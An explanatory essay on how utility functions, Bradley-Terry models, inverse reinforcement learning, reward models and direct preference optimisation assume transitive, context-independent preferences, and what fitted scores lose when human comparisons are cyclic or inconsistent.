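# Learning preferences as utility functions, and what the restriction loses

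## What does it mean to represent preferences by a utility function?

A utility function assigns each option one number, so that a person prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Economists have used utility functions for more than a century to describe what people want. Most methods by which AI systems learn what people want use them too. For example, a chatbot's developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a neural network to give each answer a single score that agrees with people's choices. This can work only if the choices have a structure that single numbers can reproduce. Economists, psychologists and philosophers worked out that structure decades ago, both for one person with settled preferences and for a crowd whose choices are mixed.

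According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), earlier economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and a person preferred X to Y because X yielded more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should keep to comparisons. Since then, economists have treated preferences as basic and utility as a way of representing them.

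### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a subjective comparison in which a person or group rates X above Y. The weaker relation "at least as good as" is a convenient starting point. A person prefers X to Y if they find X at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X, and is indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other.

Preferences are *complete* if the person can compare every pair of options in this way. Indifference counts as a comparison, but having no answer does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example of a gap, in which someone cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers think such a gap is not irrational. According to the same entry, most decision theorists require only that the person could fill it without breaking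 the other rules.

A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever they find A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. The simplest violation is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles can arise when a different feature decides each comparison. In one philosopher's example, someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1's red ball to box 2's, box 2's green ball to box 3's, and box 3's blue ball to box 1's, and are indifferent between the other balls in each pair. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a drinker may be indifferent to each added grain from 0 to 999 but still prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Many economists regard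 transitivity as a requirement of reason, partly because a trader could lead someone with cyclic preferences through a series of swaps back to the goods they started with, charging them for each swap (the "money pump").

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that match a set of numbers must have both properties, because of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

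The economist Mark Dean proves the other direction in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. The first option can have any number. Suppose some options already have numbers that match the person's preferences, and we add a new one. If the person is indifferent between the new option and an existing one, it gets the same number. If it is better than all the existing options, it gets the highest number plus one, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets the lowest minus one. Otherwise, it gets the number halfway between the lowest-numbered option above it and the highest-numbered option below it. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases applies. Transitivity guarantees that there is a gap between those two numbers, because the person must prefer every option above the new one to every option below it.

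With a cycle there is no room. Suppose A already has a higher number than B, and the newcomer C beats A but loses to B. Then C needs a number above A's and below B's, and no such number exists. (With infinitely many options the two properties are no longer enough, as Gérard Debreu showed in 1954, but the sets of answers that people actually compare are finite.)

The numbers this construction produces mean very little beyond their order. Dean gives Jaffa Cakes a utility of 3, Kit Kats 2 and a bag of Lays 1, then points out that utilities of 100,000, −1 and −2 describe the same choices equally well. No record of such choices could show that someone likes Kit Kats twice as much as Lays.

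Preferences over gambles can give the size of utility differences a meaning. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility from preferences over options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, which the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls lotteries. They required these preferences to be complete and transitive and added two conditions. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, and the person is indifferent between B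 for certain and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, then B has utility 0.7. The theorem does not apply to someone whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

### From fixed preferences to probabilities

Data on preferences rarely look like a fixed relation. The same person may answer the same question differently on Tuesday, and different people disagree, so what a researcher has is a percentage: 70% of judgements favour A over B. The usual way to get from percentages to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each option has a positive strength, and

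P(X beats Y) = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y).

Let X have strength 4, Y strength 2 and Z strength 1. Then X beats Y with probability 4/6, or 67%, and Y beats Z with probability 2/3, also 67%. X beats Z with probability 4/5, or 80%. In odds the pattern is simpler: 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds multiply along the chain. If each option's score is the logarithm of its strength, multiplication turns into addition, and the model becomes

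log-odds that X beats Y = score of X − score of Y.

The gap between two scores now has a meaning, since it determines how lopsided the judgements are. The level of the scores still has no meaning, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can therefore give identical comparisons even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

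Transitivity has several probabilistic versions of different strengths. Suppose 80% of judgements favour A over B and 70% favour B over C. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that at least 50% favour A over C. A moderate version requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two figures, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 80%, the larger. The Bradley-Terry model requires an exact figure. The odds are 4 and 7/3, and their product is 28/3, so 90.3% must favour A over C. The older Thurstone model, which uses the bell curve where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, gives about 91%. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes these conditions as nested, meaning that any data that fit Bradley-Terry or Thurstone satisfy the strong condition, and any data that satisfy the strong condition satisfy the moderate and weak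 ones.

Strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model that gives each option a fixed score and, at each judgement, adds independent noise of the same kind to every score. A violation too large to be due to chance therefore counts against all such models at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the condition on choices made by language models and found significant violations in every language model and dataset it examined.

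### Three assumptions of different strength

People who say that preferences "have a utility function" may be assuming any of three things. The weakest is that some ranking of the options agrees with the majority choice in every pair. This is weak stochastic transitivity, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) observes is exactly transitivity of the relation "chosen at least half the time". It rules out only majorities that form a cycle, and doesn't limit how large the majorities are.

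For example, a utility function cannot represent preferences among three options where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

A ranking that agrees with the majorities for A over B and for B over C must put A above C. But the majority prefers C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

A majority cycle can arise even when nobody has cyclic preferences. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Someone with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so in a group of such people the percentages who agree with each majority add up to at most 200. In the earlier three-option example they add up to 210, so if the same people judged all three pairs, at least one in ten of them gave cyclic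 answers. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to that example still produces three numbers, but *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that such results are hard to interpret once the weak condition fails.

A stronger assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the log-odds of one option beating another equal the difference between their scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that scores that fit perfectly exist if and only if the log-odds of each option over the next sum to zero around every loop of options. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent condition for three options, which is that the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. The model therefore allows cycles to appear by chance in a handful of judgements, but it doesn't allow one direction to be more probable than the other.

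Preference data can tilt towards a cycle and still have a consistent ranking. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov start from scores that put A one unit above B and B one unit above C, then add a loop that favours A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts. If the units are log-odds, the percentages are as follows.

| Strength of the loop | A over B | B over C | A over C | What still holds |
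|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Exact scores |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 83% | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | Only a ranking |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% | No ranking |

The loop is the *cyclic component*, the part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce. When the loop is 0.4 or 1, it shows only in the sizes of the wins, because A still beats B and C, and B still beats C.

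Such mismatches occur in practice. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Their results against the same other models imply that the larger should beat the smaller 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. These results rank the two models correctly but understate the larger one's odds of winning. The paper explains the gap with an old idea from choice theory, that when two options are nearly identical, the few details in which they differ decide the vote.

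The most demanding assumption is that the scores don't depend on the circumstances or on the menu, which is the set of options on offer. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard formulation of the menu part in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing X over Y are the same in every menu that contains both. With the strengths 4, 2 and 1 from before, someone offered all three options picks X 57% of the time, Y 29% and Z 14%, so X is still twice as likely as Y. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the axiom as the probabilistic form of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. The axiom rules out *menu-dependence*, where adding Z changes the odds of choosing X over Y.

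Luce's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), implies the Bradley-Terry formula when the menu has two options, but the formula does not imply the axiom. A person could fit the formula perfectly on every pair and still pick Y most often from the full menu of three, and the pairwise data would not reveal it. Writers often conflate the two. *Whose Preferences?*, from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, for instance, lists IIA as an assumption of Bradley-Terry. The assumption enters when a system uses scores learned from pairs to predict or make a choice among many answers. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that existing methods of training on human feedback use models that assume IIA, and that they can reward answers at odds with people's preferences as a result.

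IIA and transitivity are separate properties even when choice is not random. In that setting, IIA requires that whatever a person picks from a large menu, they also pick from any smaller menu that still contains it. Dean points out that someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and who never faces all three together, does not violate this condition. Yet no utility function fits those choices.

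Preferences can depend on circumstances as much as on the menu of options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. The Stanford course gives the example of a conference reviewer who becomes less tolerant of marginal papers as the pile of assignments grows. In preference learning, the term *context-dependence* covers both changes with the menu and changes with the circumstances.

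A utility function can represent preferences that change with circumstances if the circumstances are part of each option's description, so that "wood when cold" and "wood when homeless" get separate numbers. A reward model, the neural network that scores a chatbot's answers, does this by scoring each answer given the user's prompt. It cannot adjust its scores for anything missing from its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing influences *hidden context*. Its examples include differences between the people who judge and the mixing of judgements made by different criteria.

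## How do inverse reinforcement learning and reward models assume a utility function?

An AI system can learn what people want from their behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or from their stated comparisons, as in reward modelling. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that both methods, and a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Each method makes this assumption at a different step.

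### From behaviour to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or response, and trains a system to make the total large. Such a rule is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

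*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out the standard form of the problem. A person picks an action in each of a series of states, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. The observer sees the person's *policy*, which is how often they take each action in each state. An unknown reward function assigns a number to every step, and the person cares about the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted total the person can expect afterwards if they act as well as possible.

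The observer then needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest is that the person always takes an action with the highest value. People make mistakes, though, so many algorithms assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

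The number β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. The last step is to search for a reward function that reproduces the observed behaviour under this formula.

Suppose a commuter can walk to work along a road in 10 minutes or through a park in 14, and takes the park on 73% of mornings. The observer assumes that each minute of walking has a reward of −1 and that the park adds an unknown reward p. Ignoring discounting, the road has value −10 and the park has value p − 14. Under the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds of choosing the park equal β times the difference between those values, or β × (p − 4). A share of 73% corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so if β is 1, p is about 5, and the park is worth about five minutes of walking. If the observer assumes β is 0.5, the same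 choices give a p of about 6. If the observer assumes the commuter never errs, p must be exactly 4, because such a commuter would use both routes only if they were equally good.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and recognised that many reward functions can explain the same policy. If the commuter took the park route every morning, any p of 4 or more would fit. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, because it makes every policy equally good.

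Later researchers, notably Brian Ziebart, derived models of noisy choice from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random behaviour consistent with the observed behaviour. In one version, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for random choices. Skalse and Abate suggest that this bonus can capture a reluctance to rely on plans that a single mistake would ruin. For example, a traveller may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing one connection would make them arrive later than the direct train. Most current algorithms still assume faultless choice, Boltzmann rationality or this entropy bonus.

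These methods all look for a reward function, so they assume transitive preferences before using any data on behaviour. The Boltzmann formula, which Tan and colleagues note is a case of Luce's choice axiom, adds the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so opening another route would not change the odds of choosing the park over the road. Adding up rewards imposes the single scale, because it combines minutes and scenery into one total at a fixed rate of exchange.

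Inverse reinforcement learning will return a reward function even if the person doesn't have one. If they do, a slightly wrong assumption can still distort the result. Skalse and Abate prove that a mild error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Demonstrations also have practical drawbacks. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that someone has to be able to do the task well, that the system struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging which of two attempts is better is easier than demonstrating the task. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed learning from such judgements, an approach later called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

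Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how it works for a language model. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses. They then have this starting model produce two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The reward model is often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts that number to make the *logistic loss* small:

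loss = −log P(the preferred response wins),

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If the preferred response leads by 1, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. With a lead of 3 the chance is 95% and the loss 0.05, but if the preferred response trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training on one judgement therefore pushes the preferred response up and the other down, and pushes hardest when the scores are in the wrong order. If many people judge the same pair and 73% favour one response, the pushes balance when it leads by about 1.

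Only the differences between scores matter, and people compare only responses to the same prompt, so we cannot tell from the scores whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

The method assumes transitivity when it gives each response its own score. In the three-option example, the majorities of 90%, 60% and 60% correspond to log-odds of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4 around the loop. These add up to 3, but differences between scores must add up to zero around a loop, so no amount of data or training will make the predictions match all three majorities.

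A reward model uses a single scale because it fits one score to everybody's judgements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats the judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in measuring a common truth. If one judge values brevity and another values detail, both judgements go into the same score, and the model's users cannot see how training traded them off.

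Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual objective is

average score − λ × distance from the starting model,

where the distance measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ).

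For example, suppose the starting model gives response X 20% of the time and Y 80%, and X's reward is 1 higher. With λ at 0.5, the odds of X over Y are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of X rises to 65%. With λ at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can in this way magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) enters at this step because scores learned from pairs of responses are now used to choose among every response the model could write. The difference between the scores of X and Y changes their relative odds by the same factor, whatever other responses are possible.

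### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can leave out the separate reward model. They started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

score = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + a term shared by all responses to the prompt.

The term shared by both scores takes a lot of computation, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores, so the term cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the language model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation puts this expression into the logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

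In the example with λ at 0.5, the probability of X rose from 20% to 65%, a factor of 3.2, and the probability of Y fell from 80% to 35%, a factor of 0.44. The logarithms of those factors differ by 2, and multiplying that difference by λ recovers the original gap of 1. Anyone who has both models' probabilities could therefore calculate the scores.

In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the shortcut controlled the sentiment of text better than the longer procedure and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, it can represent every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can, apart from the shared term. It cannot represent anything more, because each response has only one number, the logarithm of its probability ratio. A policy trained this way therefore cannot fit a cycle any better than a reward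 model can.

| Method | Assumes transitivity when | Assumes IIA when | Assumes a single scale when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | It supposes that a reward function exists | It uses the Boltzmann formula | It adds up the rewards from different steps |
| Reward modelling | It gives each response its own score | Policy training applies scores from pairs to all possible responses | It fits one score to all judges and criteria |
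| Direct preference optimisation | A probability ratio takes the place of the score | Ratios fitted to pairs govern all possible responses | It fits one policy to all judges and criteria |

### Limits of rewarding one step at a time

Some failures that people attribute to utility functions come from the narrower assumption that rewards are *Markovian*. Reinforcement learning usually makes this assumption, which means that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and the total is the discounted sum of these rewards. A utility function over whole histories can instead assign any number to each history.

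*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three kinds of task that Markovian rewards mostly cannot express. In this paper, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. Requiring only that the best policy rank first would be too easy, since any fixed rule that picks one action in each state is the best policy under some reward. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank flawed policies correctly.

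The first kind of task has several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step, can express such a task only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a care robot looks after two patients, and its owner wants to maximise the help received by whichever patient gets less. The right patient to help next depends on how much help each has already had, which a Markovian reward cannot take into account.

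Whether a utility function over histories can express this goal depends on what "gets less" means. If it refers to what actually happens, the utility of a history is the smaller of the two patients' totals. Skalse and Abate instead compare the patients' *average* totals under each policy. Under their definition, tossing a coin to decide which patient gets all the help is better than choosing either one for certain, because each then gets half on average. No utility function over histories can represent this preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss is never higher than that of both outcomes. The preference breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, but it is still complete and transitive, and a number for each whole policy can represent it.

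A risk-averse person might prefer a policy that reliably earns a total of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards can't do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two such rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals can differ only in zero point and unit, so one can't be a curved version of the other. A utility function over histories can represent risk aversion. For example, if the utility of a history is the square root of its total, the safe policy has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

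The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. A suitable reward may exist in an environment where few sequences are possible. But finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the system *could* do. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the system ever to return. For any one environment, a designer could work out which states allow a return and reward the system accordingly, but no single Markovian reward expresses the instruction in every environment. A utility function over histories has the same limitation. If a robot walks through a door and never tries it again, its history is the same whether or not the door locked behind it. The utility function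 can assign the two cases different values only if the description of each option includes how the environment works.

Designers can often get around the Markovian limit by adding memory to the state. If the state includes running totals, a step-by-step reward can depend on how much help each patient has had or how much the system has already earned. Tan and colleagues also point to *reward machines*, which keep track of progress through a task. Most reward-learning algorithms use neither method, and Skalse and Abate conclude that these algorithms will misdescribe people with these kinds of preferences.

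Reward models for chatbots largely avoid the problem. They score a complete response, and the prompt can include the whole conversation so far.

### What developers now use as rewards

Language model developers now rely much less on reward models trained only on human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three main sources of reward: human feedback, answers a program can check, and *rubrics* (written lists of criteria).

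In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the assumptions about preferences do no harm, because correctness doesn't depend on which other answers are available, and preferring correct answers to wrong ones cannot create a cycle. But developers may also want to reward style or brevity, and then they have to decide how much weight to give each.

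DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, dropped conventional scalar reward models when it trained its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules or test cases work well for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model itself evaluates responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to answer. This needs far fewer human judgements, but every response still needs a numerical score, because DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

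Rubrics usually produce that number by addition. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the response's scores on each criterion. If accuracy has weight 0.7 and clarity 0.3, a response that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity gets 0.75, and one that scores 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.76. Users can inspect these weights, which they cannot do with an ordinary reward model, but the formula still places every response on a single scale. Developers can at least adapt rubrics to circumstances by generating a different one for each prompt.

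NVIDIA uses a judge model that reads two responses together (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. The score for one response can therefore depend on the other, so the judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which an ordinary reward model cannot do.

Combining pairwise comparisons into reward scores removes any cycle among them. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA had a judge compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, then combined the results into reward scores. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a simple version of this as a baseline, in which a response's reward depends on the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge's verdicts on three responses form a cycle, each response wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same win rate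 and training treats them as equally good, even though the judge had a preference in every pair.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) cites this need for conversion as a drawback of pairwise judges and scores each response separately instead. Its 4-billion-parameter judge predicted preferences more accurately on average than 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric judges. Nash learning keeps the pairwise preferences and trains the policy against them directly.

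## What does a fitted score return when no score matches the comparisons?

Fitting a reward model always produces scores, even when no scores could match the comparisons. Whether matching scores exist depends on whether they must match the majority in each pair or the exact percentages.

### When matching scores exist

Some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any set of responses in which every pair has a majority. As before, no scores can fit a cycle. If there is no cycle, we can score each option by how many others it beats. If X beats Y, then X must also beat everything that Y beats, because otherwise there would be a cycle. X's count also includes Y itself, so X scores higher than Y.

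Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. For ten responses, there are 120 triples to check.

Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce every percentage only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that this condition is also sufficient by constructing the scores. One option gets a score of zero. Any other option's score is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs from it to the first option. Different chains give the same total, because going out along one and back along another makes a loop, where the log-odds sum to zero. Each option therefore gets a single score, and the difference between two options' scores equals the log-odds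 for that pair.

Here too, checking triples is enough if people have compared every pair. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that currency traders rely on the same result: if no round trip through three currencies is profitable, no longer one is either. Checking triples can fail when comparisons are missing. If people compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no complete triples to check, but the loop of four may still not sum to zero.

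The test for percentages is stricter than the test for majorities. In a majority cycle, all the log-odds around the loop are positive, so they cannot sum to zero and the data fail both tests. Data with a cyclic component can still have a consistent ranking, as in the example from Singh and Davidov, and such data fail only the test for percentages.

Percentages from a limited number of judgements almost never pass the stricter test exactly, so the practical question is whether they miss by more than chance would explain. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* found that percentages from Chatbot Arena votes do.

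### The part that scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues use a technique from geometry called the Hodge decomposition to split the comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that they can't. Applied to log-odds, the technique finds the scores whose differences have the smallest sum of squared gaps from the data, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The differences between these scores are the score part, and the remainder is the cyclic component.

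If people compare every pair equally often, an option's score in this split is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the total number of options. In the three-option example, A has log-odds of 2.2 against B and −0.4 against C, so its score is 1.8/3, or 0.6. C gets 0 and B gets −0.6.

| Pair | Share of judgements | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
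| B over C | 60% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The score part sums to zero around the loop, so the cyclic component contains the loop's entire total of 3, divided equally among the pairs. The squared sizes of the two parts always add up to the squared size of the original log-odds, so the cyclic component's share of that sum measures how much of the data is cyclic. In this example it is 58%.

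Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the remainder with any ranking, to show how far to trust it. They also distinguish loops of three from longer loops that loops of three can't explain. If nearly all the inconsistency is in loops of three, the order of closely ranked options may be unreliable while the broad order is sound. For example, gourmets as a group might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all of them might prefer any of the second three foods to any of the first.

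Leaving out the cyclic component makes predictions worse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* measures the cost with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Here that is the extra logistic loss per comparison, relative to a model that predicts the true percentages. When the log-odds are small, even the best scores have an extra loss of about

1/8 × average squared cyclic component,

where the average again gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often. The eighth comes from the shape of the logistic curve near 50%. Changing the log-odds by d changes the probability by about d/4, and an error of e in a probability near one half adds about 2e² to the loss. Substituting d/4 for e gives d²/8.

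*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example where each of three options beats the next two-thirds of the time. The log-odds are all 0.69 and the best scores are equal, so the data are entirely cyclic. The formula gives an extra loss of 0.060, close to the true figure of 0.057. In our three-option example, the log-odds are larger and the formula is less accurate, giving 0.126 when the true figure is 0.095. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the extra loss that does not require small log-odds and grows with the square of the loop sum.

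An extra loss of 0.095 is substantial. In the three-option example, predicting 50% for every comparison would give a loss of 0.693, and predicting the true percentages would give 0.557. The best scores give 0.652, so they achieve only 30% of the possible improvement.

### Why the fit ranks options by Borda score

An option's *Borda score* is the average chance that it beats another option drawn at random from the comparison set. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule based on it in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. It does not require the options' chances of beating each other to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

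Consider raising or lowering one option's score while the others stay fixed. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in either direction makes no difference to it. For the logistic loss, this happens exactly when

average predicted win rate of X = Borda score of X.

The predicted chance that X beats Z depends only on their fitted scores, and it rises with the score of X. If we average this chance over every Z in the set, counting X against itself as a 50% tie, the result is an increasing function of X's score, and the function is the same for every option. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

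Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's work on chess ratings, though Zermelo and several later authors assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the full result for training on human feedback.

In the three-option example, A beats B 90% of the time and C 40% of the time, so its Borda score is 65%. C's score is 50% and B's is 35%. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The fitted scores are closer together than the scores in the Hodge split, because minimising the logistic loss matches least squares only when log-odds are small.

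| Pair | Actual | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit gets two of the three majorities wrong, so for those pairs it predicts worse than a coin toss. Each prediction in the table is 20 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because the fit must match every option's average win rate. If it underestimates A's win rate against B, it must overestimate A's win rate against C by the same amount.

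Any ranking must contradict at least one majority in a cycle, but the fitted order A, C, B contradicts two. The orders A, B, C and C, A, B each contradict only one. If people make 100 judgements on each pair, the fitted order contradicts 130 of the 300 judgements, and each of the other two contradicts 110. A voting method named after John Kemeny selects the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. However, Jiang and colleagues note that finding this order is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large sets of options, whereas finding the least-squares scores is easy.

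Policy training can then magnify the error. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and the penalty λ is 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time and C less than 2%, even though 60% of judgements favour C over A.

### How an option that beats every other can come second

The fitted score can also rank the wrong option first when the majorities form a consistent ranking. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds of each choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by how much attention the judges pay to it. They pay a lot of attention to the difference between B and C, and little to the other two. The resulting log-odds are equal for A over B and A over C, and five times as large for B over C. If the smaller log-odds are 0.4, the percentages are as follows:

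| Pair | Actual | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

Every majority favours the better option. A is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the fit puts B first, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the percentages only if these sum to 0, and they sum to 2.

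Borda scores explain the result. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins only 40% against A, but it wins 88% against C, which raises its average to 64%, above A's.

More data would not correct the order, because the fit already uses the true percentages. Someone with only those percentages also couldn't know that A was worth more than B, since they don't show how attentive people were.

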